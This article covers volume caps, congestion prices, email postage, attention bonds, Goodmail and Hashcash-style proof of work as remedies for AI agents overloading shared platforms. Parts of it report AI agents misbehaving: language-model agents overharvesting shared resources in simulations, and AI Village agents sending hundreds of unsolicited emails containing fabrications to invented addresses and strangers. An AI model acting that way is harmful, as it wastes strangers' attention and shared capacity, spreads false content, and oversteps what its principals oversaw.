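# Volume caps and congestion prices for AI agents on shared online platforms

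## Why cheap actions strain shared platforms, and the two basic remedies

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that acts online with some autonomy on behalf of a person or organisation (its principal). Agents can send email, submit papers and code, file requests with public offices and place orders on exchanges, and each extra action costs the principal almost nothing. The services that receive these actions are shared platforms, where many users draw on the same servers, reviewers' hours or readers' attention and can together exhaust these resources.

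An operator can keep load within capacity in two basic ways. A volume cap sets a maximum number of actions per account, person or period. A congestion price is a charge per action that rises with the load. Road tolls are a familiar example. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes a typical scheme in which drivers pay to enter a city centre, the charge varies with the time of day, and the goal is a price just high enough to keep traffic moving.

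Many institutions long managed without volume caps or congestion prices because writing takes time. Naito (2026) observes in *Flow-by-Flow* that the labour of drafting a patent application or a paper used to hold submissions to roughly what examiners and reviewers could handle, so offices could process everything promptly without ever having chosen to. That labour is a form of friction, the time, effort or money an action requires, and language models remove much of it. Research that Naito cites found that scientists who adopted language models raised their output by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the jump to AI drafting. One month at one office is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the research on scientists.

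Web traffic shows something similar. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to platforms, an agent answering a single query may generate 20 times the traffic of a human user, though programs that collect training data still account for most of the automated load. Review capacity doesn't grow nearly as fast. Naito calculates that if load grows 30% a year, doubling review capacity once delays overload by 2.6 years.

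Reviewers' hours are a common-pool resource. It is hard to keep people from using such a resource, and, as Ostrom defines it in *Reformulating the Commons*, one person's use leaves less for others. *The Drama of the Commons*, by Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, gives fisheries, forests and the atmosphere as examples. A moderator's time also fits the definition, since minutes spent on one post can't be spent on the next. The delay that a post causes for everyone behind it in the queue is an externality, a harm to others that the person or agent causing it does not bear.

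The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders who share an open pasture will ruin it, because each keeps the whole gain from one more animal and bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass. Since no herder gains by holding back alone, Hardin concluded that restraint has to come from enforceable rules or private ownership. Communities have often done better than Hardin predicted, and Ostrom notes in *Beyond Markets and States* that people overharvest less once they can talk to each other.

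Agents with no instructions about restraint seem to overuse shared resources, as Hardin's herders did. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Under neutral instructions, the models depleted the resource quickly in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. Reid and colleagues doubt that voluntary restraint can fix this, since an organisation that tells its agents to hold back loses its share to others. They want the shared environment to enforce the limit through prices, quotas or rationing. Pattison and colleagues accept server load as a legitimate reason to restrict agents, but only by the least restrictive means that works. This would count against a ban wherever a cap or a charge is enough.

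Different actions use up different limited resources. Email uses up recipients' attention, while papers and code use up reviewers' time. Requests to government use up legal processing, the staff hours needed to answer them lawfully. A surge of requests that strains such a service is called agentic flooding. Trades use up matching capacity, the computing power with which an exchange pairs buy orders with sell orders.

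### A platform that can check 400 posts a day

Suppose a platform's moderators can check 400 posts a day and 500 arrive. Two hundred people use it, with one account each: 100 of them post once a day, 60 post twice, and 40 run agents that post seven times. Posts that nobody reaches carry over to the next day, so the backlog $Q$ follows

$$Q_{t+1} = \max(0,\; Q_t + A_t - K)$$

where $A_t$ is the number of arrivals on day $t$ and $K$ is capacity. With 500 arrivals and a capacity of 400 the backlog is 100 posts after one day and 3,000 after thirty, when a new post waits seven and a half days. The excess is only 25%, but the delay keeps growing for as long as the excess lasts.

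Congestion can make reviews less careful as well as slower. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who spends less effort on an item of the same apparent risk when the queue is congested. Naito cites evidence of this from patent offices, where examiners with fewer hours per application search less and grant more applications, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

Now the operator caps each account at two posts a day. Arrivals fall to 100 + 120 + 80 = 300, and the backlog is gone in thirty days. But the cap is crude, because once the queue is empty, the platform still turns away 200 agent posts a day, some of which may be good, even though the moderators have time to check 100 more. The cap does guarantee that no more than 400 posts arrive each day, even if all 200 people use their full allowance.

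Alternatively, the operator can charge for each post. Assume that every cent of the charge deters ten posts a day. At ten cents, 400 posts a day remain, and the charge has removed those worth less than ten cents to their senders, regardless of who sends them. This stops the backlog from growing but doesn't clear it. To clear it, the operator has to raise the charge temporarily to, say, 15 cents, so that only 350 posts arrive each day and the queue shrinks by 50 a day. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) states that services running language models should price each job at its own service cost plus the cost of the extra delay it imposes on others. A flat charge per item can't do this, since an identical job causes more delay at a busy hour.

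Then every user opens three accounts.

| Rule | One account each | Three accounts each |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 500 posts; backlog grows by 100 a day | 500 posts; backlog grows by 100 a day |
| Cap of two posts per account | 300 posts; backlog shrinks by 100 a day | 460 posts; backlog grows by 60 a day |
| Charge of ten cents per post | 400 posts; backlog steady | 400 posts; backlog steady |

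The cap now allows six posts per person, so the agents post six times instead of seven and the platform is overloaded again. If everyone used the full allowance, 1,200 posts would arrive. The charge still works, because seven posts cost 70 cents whether they come from one account or three, but it must apply from the first post. A free allowance for each account, or a rate that rises with each account's own volume, would again reward splitting posts across accounts.

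Any per-account limit fails when one principal can open many accounts. This is the multiple-account problem, and security researchers call the tactic a Sybil attack. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed how hard it is to prevent. Without an authority that vouches for identities, two strangers can prove they are separate parties only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. A party with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate user can therefore pass as ten users. If the platform tests newcomers one after another rather than all at once, a party can reuse the same resources for every test and create any number of false identities. Naito concludes that a cap and an identity check are inseparable.

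Agents make the problem larger. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. That is about 88 agents for each person identified.

Prices have a different weakness. Wealth varies far more between people than the hours in their day, so a fee high enough to matter to a large company would shut out many individuals. Naito proposes a wait instead of a fee. Anyone who exceeds the ordinary limits must wait in person, with an identity document, for a period that grows with the burden of the submission. A company could still hire people to wait, but it would need more of them for every extra filing. Naito presents the scheme as proof that limiting use through waiting time is possible, but does not recommend it as it stands because it would fall hardest on people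 with disabilities and those who live far from an office.

### Weitzman's argument

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) asks whether a regulator should use a charge or a cap, with pollution as the running example. If the regulator knows everything, the two work equally well. In the example above, a charge of ten cents and a total cap of 400 posts have the same effect. The choice matters when the regulator has to set the charge or cap before knowing how much value people would lose by holding back. A charge then leaves the quantity uncertain, while a cap fixes the quantity but leaves the lost value uncertain.

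With the signs rearranged for a harmful activity, Weitzman's result is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{2c^2}\,(c - b)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the expected advantage of a price over a quantity limit, and $\sigma^2$ is the mean squared error in the regulator's estimate of users' marginal cost, meaning what they lose by giving up one more action. The slope $c$ measures how fast marginal cost rises as users give up more actions, and $b$ measures how fast the damage from one more action rises as actions accumulate. A limit is better when $b$ is larger than $c$, and a price is better when $b$ is smaller. Greater uncertainty increases the difference between the two remedies but does not change which is better.

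On the example platform, $c$ is a tenth of a cent per post. Suppose the 400th post does ten cents' worth of harm, and the operator has underestimated the value of every post to its sender by six cents. A ten-cent charge then lets in 460 posts rather than 400, while a total limit of 400 still lets in 400.

- If each further post does 0.02 cents more harm than the one before, the ideal number is 450. The charge overshoots by 10 posts and the limit falls short by 50. For a typical error of six cents, the formula puts the charge ahead by $1.44 a day.
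- If each further post does half a cent more harm than the one before, the ideal number is 410. The charge overshoots by 50 and the limit falls short by 10. The limit is ahead by $7.20 a day.

Weitzman's example of steep damage is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. A review team of fixed size has much the same kind of threshold. Below capacity, an extra submission takes a few minutes to review, but above capacity it joins a queue that never clears. An office with a legal deadline for replies probably has a similar threshold. Damage rises gently where the operator can rent more servers by the hour, because the next thousand requests cost about as much to serve as the last thousand. A charge equal to that cost is then close to right whatever the demand turns out to be.

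Some of Weitzman's other points favour prices on large platforms. Prices work better as the number of independent users grows, because a single charge makes the least valuable actions drop out first. Equal caps block a user's valuable third post just as they block a worthless one. The comparison also assumes that the regulator can't change its choice for a while. If it can adjust continually and users respond at once, it no longer matters which instrument it chooses. An online service can change its charge every minute, and agents can respond as quickly, so steep damage is a weaker objection to prices there than it was for a pollution agency in 1974. It remains a serious objection for peer review, where an author has spent weeks on a paper before any price could take effect.

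Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, gives a newer argument in favour of caps. The paper assumes that the regulator can choose any schedule of charges but knows only the average harm per item, not whose items do the harm. The regulator picks the schedule that does best in the worst case. If the heaviest users might also do the most harm per item, or if the regulator has no idea how harm relates to use, the best schedule is a plain ceiling with no charge below it, because in the worst case all the harm comes from the people who consume most. If heavy users are known to do less harm per item, the best policy is a uniform charge equal to the average harm.

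An operator often can't tell whether a very active agent belongs to a spammer or to a careful firm with a well-tested tool. By Kang's reasoning, this uncertainty favors a cap. But Kang's ceiling applies to a person's total consumption, and a platform sees only accounts. The argument therefore helps only platforms that have already dealt with the problem of people using multiple accounts.

### Limits on number and limits on length

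Naito treats load as the number of items multiplied by the review time each one needs, and a cap on posts limits only the number. Suppose the moderators spend three minutes on each post, so that 400 posts fill 1,200 minutes a day. The cap of two per account reduced the number of posts to 300. If the agents' principals respond by putting more into each post, and the average review time rises to five minutes, 300 posts need 1,500 minutes, the same overload the platform had before the cap.

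Patent offices have dealt with this response for years, and they charge for size as well as number. The European Patent Office charges a fee for every claim (a numbered statement of what the patent would protect) beyond the fifteenth and every page beyond the thirty-fifth. After it introduced excess-claims fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Where offices charge for claims but effectively not for length, specifications have grown longer for two decades. The US patent office adopted a hard limit in 2007, allowing 25 claims as of right, but rescinded it in 2009 after a court challenge.

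Naito proposes counting several features of each application and multiplying the counts into a single score, so that an applicant who shortens the text but adds claims gains little. Nobody has yet tested such a score against actual review times, and Naito expects language models to get better at gaming it. In Naito's simulations, which assume that running the limits takes some money away from hiring reviewers, a cap on the number of items alone left the median year of overload unchanged at year five, while adding the score moved it to year eight. Those runs also assume that the work per item grows by 10% to 40% a year, for which there is no direct evidence. When Naito set that growth to zero, the cap alone kept the load within capacity for the full thirty years.

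## Email: the economics of spam and the attempts to charge postage

A patent office that charges for extra claims already collects a fee from every applicant, but email has no such fee, and anyone can write to any address. Economists and engineers have long proposed postage, a small fee that the sender pays for each message. Because spam is a business, researchers can estimate how much postage would make it unprofitable.

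### What one spam campaign earned

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured a live spam campaign by infiltrating Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers that obey a remote operator). Storm's master servers sent instructions through intermediate machines to other infected computers, which composed and sent the spam. The researchers ran eight of the intermediate machines and changed the instructions passing through them so that the links in the emails led to websites the researchers controlled. One site copied the online pharmacy that Storm was advertising. Visitors could fill a shopping basket, but the checkout button produced an error page, and the researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale. They added no spam to what Storm was already sending.

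Over 26 days, the infected computers received instructions to send 347,590,389 pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted roughly 82.7 million of them, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to make purchases, which totaled $2,731.88.

That is $7.86 per million emails, so postage of a thousandth of a cent per email would have cost more than the campaign brought in. If senders owed postage only on emails that a mail server accepted, the campaign would have broken even at about $33 per million accepted. If the spammer was an affiliate who kept half of each sale, which is near the top of the usual range for pharmacy commissions, the break-even postage would have been about $4 per million sent. A one-cent stamp costs $10,000 per million, at least 300 times as much as any of these figures.

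Twenty-eight sales is a small sample, and chance alone could put the true revenue between about $5 and $11 per million emails. Kanich and colleagues also warn strongly against applying their conversion rates to other campaigns. But this campaign's revenue would have to be several hundred times higher than estimated to cover a one-cent stamp on each email.

Spammers for hire reportedly charged just under $80 per million emails, about ten times what the pharmacy campaign's emails earned. The campaign would have lost money at that price, but Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's operators ran it themselves and so never paid the retail rate. If so, the margins may have been thin enough for even a modest new cost to hurt.

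Spammers could respond to postage by sending fewer, better-aimed messages. With a one-cent stamp and $50 of commission per sale, a campaign needs one sale per 5,000 emails to break even, whereas Storm made one per 12.4 million. Direct mail already costs advertisers much more than this postage would. Kanich and colleagues cite rough figures of $250 to $1,000 per thousand pieces, with a response rate of 2.15%. Postage would probably have ended indiscriminate bulk email but not targeted advertising.

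The case for charging rests on the gap between what spam earns and what it costs everyone else. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise gross about $200 million. Spam therefore does about $100 of harm for each dollar of revenue. The revenue estimate relies on work by researchers, such as Kanich and colleagues, who infiltrated spammers' operations. The cost estimate combines the time users lose with firms' spending on equipment and filtering. The ratio is, if anything, too low, since it compares American costs with worldwide revenue. The cost estimate is also more cautious than the $50 billion that others often cite.

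All of this assumes that the spammer pays the postage. Storm sent its mail from other people's computers. It used 31,348 of them for the pharmacy campaign and assigned about 11,000 emails to each. If software on those computers could spend from their owners' accounts, a one-cent charge would have left the average owner with a bill of up to $111, and the spammer would have paid nothing. A prepaid balance or a daily spending limit would limit the theft. But a daily spending limit at a fixed price per message is a volume cap, so a postage scheme would need one anyway.

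### Priced email in the laboratory

*Pricing Electronic Mail to Solve the Problem of Spam* (Kraut, Sunder and colleagues, 2005) reports two laboratory experiments on email postage. The Yale Daily News described an experiment by Kraut and Sunder in which groups worked on an electronic crossword and earned money for correct answers and speed. Participants could email each other questions and answers. Some paid a flat rate for email, and others paid a small amount per message.

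Players who paid per message sent fewer emails, to fewer people, and read a larger share of what they received. They also earned less from the game, and Sunder accepted that the charge itself might be the reason. Kraut warned that too high a price could hinder communication.

The players were cooperating, so many of the emails they gave up would probably have been useful to their recipients. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to a price per message, but it provides little evidence about how well a price separates spam from mail that people want.

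Kraut and colleagues had also hoped that postage would signal importance, because recipients might infer that a message matters if a stranger has paid to send it. Recipients in the experiments did not make this inference. Postage could still work by making senders more selective, but recipients would have to sort the messages that arrived much as before.

A flat charge also applies to mail that both sender and recipients want. One Yale student pointed out that a single message to the sailing team's list might mean paying for 50 recipients. At one cent per recipient, a charity would pay $2,000 to send a newsletter to its 200,000 subscribers.

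### The attention bond

A refundable bond is meant to avoid charging for wanted mail. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposes an "attention bond" that applies only to first contact between strangers. The recipient announces a price, and her mail system discards any stranger's message that arrives without a deposit of that size. After reading the message, she decides whether to keep the deposit or return it. She can also add the sender's address to an approved list, so that later messages need no bond.

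A sender posts the bond when

$$s \ge c_s + p\varphi$$

where $s$ is what the message is worth to the sender if she reads it, $c_s$ is the cost of sending, $\varphi$ is the bond and $p$ is the chance that she keeps it. Suppose the bond is ten cents. An old friend who expects to lose it one time in fifty faces an expected cost of a fifth of a cent. An advertiser who expects to lose it 95% of the time faces 9.5 cents, or $95,000 per million messages.

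A filter has to infer from the text whether the recipient will want a message. A bond instead puts the risk of being wrong on the sender, who already knows what the message contains. Senders can't avoid the bond by opening new accounts, since each new account is unknown to the recipient and has to post its own.

Loder and colleagues also compare the bond with a hypothetical perfect filter, which costs nothing and blocks exactly those messages that the recipient would rather not read. The bond can still do better, because the filter blocks messages regardless of their value to the sender. Suppose a message takes two cents' worth of the recipient's attention and is worth nine cents to the sender. The filter would block it, even though both would be better off if the sender paid the recipient five cents to read it.

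This example, worked out from their model, shows how large the effect can be. Sixty strangers each have one message for the same person, and sending is free. Each message's value to its sender is spread evenly between zero and ten cents. Its value to the recipient, after accounting for her reading time, is spread evenly between a loss of ten cents and a gain of two cents. She keeps every bond.

| Rule | Messages read | Recipient's gain (cents) | Senders' gain (cents) | Total (cents) |
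|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 60 | −240 | 300 | 60 |
| Perfect filter | 10 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Bond of 7 cents, chosen by the recipient | 18 | 54 | 27 | 81 |
| Charge of 4 cents, paid to the recipient | 36 | 0 | 108 | 108 |

The recipient earns the most by setting a bond of seven cents. That bond produces more total benefit than the filter, but a bond of four cents, the average harm per message, would produce even more. She charges more than that because she is the only seller of her own attention.

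The bond loses to the filter when senders have little to gain. If no message is worth more than four cents to its sender, the recipient's best bond is four cents and nobody writes, whereas the perfect filter still delivers the ten messages she would like. Storm's operators earned only a thousandth of a cent per message, so a bond would have stopped their spam, but a good filter would have stopped it too.

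A central charge of four cents looks best in the table because all sixty senders face the same recipient. When senders and recipients vary, Loder and colleagues find that a uniform tax helps only by driving out an entire class of mail, even for recipients who want it. Individual bonds let recipients set different prices, which senders can read as a sign of who is interested.

Recipients can abuse attention bonds. Someone might set a bond that suggests an interest in wine, collect deposits from wine merchants and buy nothing. Sending forfeited bonds to charity would remove this motive, but recipients would no longer be paid for reading. Recipients who want a sender to keep writing have some reason to return the bond, but they may be tempted to keep the money from a one-off message. The blog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice* objected that attention bonds would take billions of dollars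 to build and would be a constant source of fraud and scams. Bonds also require reliable sender identities, since anyone who can forge an approved address can avoid posting one.

### CertifiedEmail

Goodmail Systems, founded in 2003, came closest to selling postage on a large scale. Its CertifiedEmail service checked bulk senders' identities and practices, then issued an encrypted token for each message. eWeek's *Goodmail Is a Much Misunderstood Solution* explains that receiving software verified the token and that recipients paid nothing. Senders paid what Goodmail called "a fraction of a penny" per message, according to the trade site Netimperative, and recipients saw a blue-ribbon envelope beside certified mail. An older service, BondedSender, used a bond instead of a per-message fee.

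AOL and Yahoo announced that certified messages would bypass their spam filters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, campaigned against the plan with the advocacy group MoveOn and others. EFF warned in *"Certified Mail" Allows Mass Mailers to Bypass Spam Filters* that delivery could become increasingly unreliable for nonprofits and small businesses that didn't pay. Filters were already blocking legitimate newsletters, and a provider that sells a way around its own filter has less reason to fix it for everyone else.

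The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Debate Rages Over Plan to Let Charities' Messages Bypass Spam Filters* (2006) reported that some charities strongly opposed the service, while the American Red Cross and others thought it worth considering. A large charity that raises money by email might gain more from guaranteed delivery than it paid in fees, but a volunteer group with a long mailing list and no budget could not count on such a gain.

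EFF eventually reached what it called a sort of détente with AOL and Yahoo, which promised to keep their ordinary approved-sender lists and to admit senders based on their mailing practices, not payment. Comcast, Cox, Verizon and Roadrunner later joined the scheme.

The promise protected charities, but it also gave senders little reason to buy. A well-run mailing list could usually reach the inbox for free, so paying helped only when filters made mistakes. *Goodmail shutting down* (2011), by the email delivery consultancy Word to the Wise, reports that Goodmail at one point gave its service away to customers of some bulk-mailing companies, and that staff at those companies still had trouble getting customers to adopt it. So the fee can't have been the only obstacle. Few mailbox providers took part, which made a token less useful to senders, and the shortage of certified senders gave other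 providers little reason to join.

Yahoo stopped offering preferred delivery to Goodmail's certified email in February 2010. Its representative told the consultancy Word to the Wise that Yahoo wanted more control over its incoming mail and did not want a contract to limit that control (*Yahoo stops offering preferred delivery to Goodmail certified email*, 2010). Goodmail stopped issuing tokens on 8 February 2011, after talks with a potential buyer collapsed.

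The failure of Goodmail's CertifiedEmail is weak evidence about compulsory postage, because the scheme was optional and a spammer who didn't buy a token faced the same filters as before. Van Alstyne, one of the inventors of the attention bond, told BU Today in *How to kill spam dead in its tracks* that the AOL and Yahoo plan would probably reduce fraudulent mail but increase unsolicited advertising, since advertisers with money could buy a mark of legitimacy. The money also went to companies rather than to the people whose attention the advertisers were using. Goodmail's history does suggest that it is hard to start a payment scheme on an open network, where thousands of independent mail systems would have to accept the same stamp and any of them can leave.

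### What mailbox providers adopted instead

Mailbox providers turned to measures each could apply to its own incoming mail. Filters and blocklists were already effective in 2008. One widely used blocklist included 81% of the infected computers that reported back to Kanich and colleagues, and it had listed most of those before the researchers saw them receive orders to spam. Of the computers it listed later, it added half within an hour and a half. None of the pharmacy spam reached the inboxes of the researchers' test accounts at Hotmail, and about seven in every 100,000 messages sent reached those at Gmail.

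But filters did not make spam expensive to send. Spammers responded by varying the text and sending more messages, and mail systems had to process the extra volume. Filters also miss some spam and block some wanted mail, so providers began to judge the sender as well as the text.

This requires knowing who the sender is, which email systems now establish mainly through three technical standards. SPF lets the owner of an internet domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature that ties a message to a domain. DMARC lets the owner specify how receiving servers should treat mail that fails these checks, and it requires the domain that the reader sees to match one that passed. The three standards establish that messages from the same domain come from the same party, so that party can earn a good or bad reputation, but they don't establish that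 the sender is honest.

Since February 2024, Google's *Email sender guidelines* have required everyone who writes to personal Gmail accounts to use SPF or DKIM, send over an encrypted connection and keep their rate of spam complaints low. Anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to these accounts must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and let people unsubscribe from marketing lists with one click. The rules do not cover mail sent to organisations' Google Workspace accounts.

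The threshold of 5,000 triggers these duties but doesn't stop anyone from sending more. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* explains that Google adds up all mail from the same main domain, so splitting it between subdomains doesn't avoid the threshold. A domain that sends close to 5,000 messages in one day permanently counts as a bulk sender. Google separately enforces rate limits, with quotas for each domain and each internet address, but doesn't publish a single number for them. A sender that exceeds a quota receives an error code and should wait at least ten minutes before trying again.

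Complaints matter more than volume. Google tells bulk senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%. For a sender of 5,000 messages a day, those limits are 5 and 15 complaints. Delivery suffers above 0.1%. Above 0.3%, a bulk sender also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row. Google may send messages that fail authentication to the spam folder or reject them, and it began enforcing its requirements more strictly in November 2025.

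A sender's reputation works a little like an attention bond. The sender builds up a valuable reputation, and a recipient who reads a message can destroy a small part of that reputation by clicking the spam button. No money changes hands, so recipients can't profit from false complaints and charities owe nothing for newsletters that people want. Hijackers can still send spam from someone else's domain, but the victim loses reputation rather than money.

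A new domain is cheap, so the multiple-account problem returns. Google responds by making newcomers wait. It advises them to start with a low volume and increase it slowly, and warns that a sudden doubling can bring rate limits or a loss of reputation. Friedman and Resnick, whom Loder and colleagues cite, predicted something similar. When identities are easy to get and entry is free, newcomers have to "pay their dues" before others trust them. A spammer can prepare many domains in advance, but each one takes time and may last only until people complain.

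### Agents as senders

Over two weeks in autumn 2025, AI agents tried to send about 300 unwanted emails to charities and games journalists. The agents were part of the AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage, in which several language models, each with its own computer and email account, pursue open-ended goals. Sage reported that most of the emails contained errors or fabrications. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so many of the messages reached nobody.

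On 25 December the agents' goal was to perform random acts of kindness. One of them, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, to thank him for his work. Pike replied publicly and was as furious about the AI industry's use of resources as about the message. The programmer Simon Willison traced how the email came about and argued that agents should not contact strangers without human review. Adam Binksmith of Sage responded that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, and that the team had now told them to stop sending unsolicited email.

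Google's bulk rules would not have caught this, because 300 emails in two weeks is about 21 a day, far below 5,000. A single complaint among 21 messages is a rate of nearly 5%, but the penalties Google spells out for high complaint rates apply to bulk senders. A volume cap low enough to affect this sender would also have restricted many ordinary office workers, and no cap above zero would have stopped the one email to Pike.

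Whether postage would do better depends on what the sender already spends. An agent's principal pays for inference, the computing that a language model performs to produce its output. Suppose this costs one cent per email, over a thousand times what Storm earned per message. Postage of a thousandth of a cent, enough to ruin Storm, would raise the principal's cost by only 0.1%. One-cent postage would double it. For an agent that spends 20 cents on researching each recipient, one-cent postage would add only 5%.

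An agent that spends one cent per email and earns $50 per sale breaks even at one sale in 5,000 emails without postage, or one in 2,500 with a one-cent stamp. Template spam never came near either rate, but personalised messages might, because the agent can look up each recipient and write about that person's work. Postage therefore most deters cheap text from small models, where inference may cost a hundredth of a cent per email and a one-cent stamp multiplies the cost by about a hundred. It does much less to deter a careful agent whose principal expects a good return on every message. The same applies to proposals to collect postage in computation instead of money.

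Sage was not selling anything, so postage could not have deterred its agents by exceeding their revenue. At one cent each, 300 emails would have cost three dollars, which few organisations would notice. A refundable bond of one dollar per email would have put up to $300 at risk and let Pike keep the dollar attached to his. Even then, the principal pays the charge, not the agent. Unless the operator gives the agent a budget and tells it what each message costs, the first sign of trouble is a bill or a complaint after the emails have gone out.

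## Proof of work: paying with computation, from Hashcash to Anubis

Postage schemes such as Goodmail's need someone to issue stamps and collect the money. Proof of work replaces the money with evidence that the sender's computer has done a set amount of calculation. Any recipient can check this evidence independently, without a bank or a contract.

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed the idea after one of them came back from a short holiday to 241 messages. To send message $m$ at time $t$ to address $d$, the sender's computer must calculate

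$$y = f(h(m, t, d))$$

and attach $y$ to the message. Here $h$ is a hash function, which scrambles text of any length into a short number, and $f$ is a "pricing function" that might take ten seconds to calculate and a hundredth of a second to check. The recipient's software checks $y$ and discards the message if the answer is wrong or the time is out of date. Because the address and the time go into the calculation, an answer for one recipient is useless for another. The function must also rule out bulk discounts, so that a million answers cost about a million times as much as one.

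The simplest function they suggest is finding a square root modulo a large prime number. With a 1,024-bit prime, this takes about a thousand multiplications, while checking the answer takes one. Two other functions have a secret shortcut that a central authority could use to authorize bulk mail for a fee. Friends on a recipient's approved list could skip the computation.

### Hashcash step by step

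Adam Back announced Hashcash in 1997 without knowing of Dwork and Naor's paper. As Back (2002) explains in *Hashcash*, the scheme needs no central authority and has no shortcut. The manual for the program, Debian's *hashcash*, gives this stamp as an example:

`1:24:040806:foo::511801694b4cd6b0:1e7297a`

The fields are the format version, the difficulty (24 bits), the date (6 August 2004), the recipient (here "foo"), an empty field for extensions, a random string and a counter. The sender's computer runs the whole line through SHA-1, a standard hash function with a 160-bit output. If the first 24 bits of the output are not all zero, the computer changes the counter and tries again.

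Nobody knows a way to predict the output, so a try at difficulty $k$ is like tossing $k$ coins and hoping for all tails. It succeeds with probability $p = 2^{-k}$, and the expected number of tries is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{1}{p} = 2^k$$

Each extra bit of difficulty doubles the average work needed to make a stamp. The work also varies by chance, and about one stamp in seven takes more than twice the average. The recipient needs only one hash to verify the work, whatever the difficulty. The recipient's software also checks the stamp's address and date and looks it up in a list of stamps already used. Stamps expire after 28 days by default, which keeps the list short.

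Hashcash's default difficulty is 20 bits, or 1,048,576 tries on average. The manual gives 25 seconds for a 24-bit stamp on a 3 GHz Pentium 4, so a 20-bit stamp took that machine about 1.6 seconds. If one core of a current processor manages ten million tries a second, it makes a 20-bit stamp in about a tenth of a second. Lee, Kim and Kang (2025), in *Onions Got Puzzled*, use Amazon cloud prices that work out to about five cents per core per hour. At that rate, the stamp costs about 0.00015 cents, or $1.50 per million.

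Storm's pharmacy campaign earned $7.86 per million emails, so it could have paid for 20-bit stamps out of its revenue. A one-cent stamp would have to occupy a core for 12 minutes, which requires a difficulty of about 33 bits.

As with postage, a sender gains nothing by opening more accounts, and the recipient doesn't need to know who anyone is.

### How hard would the puzzle have to be?

Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), tried to find a puzzle difficulty that would stop spammers without stopping everyone else. They used industry estimates of mail volumes and the number of computers online to calculate that the average machine sent about 60 legitimate emails a day. This figure excludes mailing lists, which they assumed would be exempt because solving a separate puzzle for every subscriber is impractical.

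In one calculation, Laurie and Clayton treated the spammer as a business that buys its own computers. A machine cost at most a dollar a day to run, and the spammer would want another dollar in profit. They thought that if puzzles made spam scarcer, its price could return to the 0.1 cents per email that spammers had once charged. A machine would then earn the two dollars by sending 2,000 emails a day, so each puzzle has to take at least 43 seconds to keep it below that number.

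The other calculation assumes that spammers steal their computing time. If they control a million machines, keeping spam to one message for every hundred legitimate emails means limiting each machine to 250 messages a day. The puzzle would then have to take 346 seconds to solve.

Laurie and Clayton compared these limits with the mail that about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider sent on one weekday. Most customers (93.5%) sent fewer than 60 emails, but a few sent far more.

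| | Spammer buys computers | Spammer hijacks a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit per machine | 2,000 a day | 250 a day |
| Limit as a multiple of average legitimate use | 8, allowing for slower home computers | 4 |
| Customers over the limit for the day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Customers over the limit in some hour | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are worse because a spammer's machine can work on puzzles around the clock, while many people switch on a computer shortly before sending mail. With the harder puzzle, even an average machine would need almost six hours a day to send its 60 emails.

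The data come from one provider on one day, and a million hijacked machines was a rough guess, but small corrections wouldn't make the scheme work. Laurie and Clayton wanted a gap of many orders of magnitude between what ordinary senders need and what spammers can do, and they found a factor of four or eight. Computers in the later Storm botnet received orders to send an average of about 430 pharmacy emails each per day. If the computers ran day and night, a 43-second puzzle would not have reduced that number, and a 346-second puzzle would have cut it by about 40%.

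Adam Back objected that the calculation ignored schemes that require proof of work only for a first contact between strangers. Laurie (2004) replied in *Proof-of-work analysis* that he and Clayton had wanted to test proof of work alone, and that such additions might change the figures but would bring many complications. By then Back was using Hashcash more modestly, to help stamped messages past spam filters, but mail without a stamp could still arrive. The spam filter SpamAssassin gave stamped mail a better score for years, then dropped the feature in 2019.

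### Varying the difficulty by reputation

Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, accept that giving every sender the same puzzle difficulty fails, and propose setting the difficulty by each sender's record. They cite research finding that more than 95% of mail from previously unseen internet addresses was spam or otherwise malicious, so a new sender starts with a puzzle that takes 350 seconds to solve. After a spam filter accepts 14 of the sender's emails, the puzzle drops to ten seconds. A single flagged email brings back the 350-second puzzle for the next 14 emails.

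Liu and Camp simulated this rule with a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail. Spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per email, and legitimate senders spent 52. This gap is much wider than a uniform puzzle can produce, but it depends heavily on the filter. The legitimate average is five times the ten-second minimum because each false alarm forces the sender to solve 14 hard puzzles. If the filter wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate mail, the same rule would raise the average to about 184 seconds.

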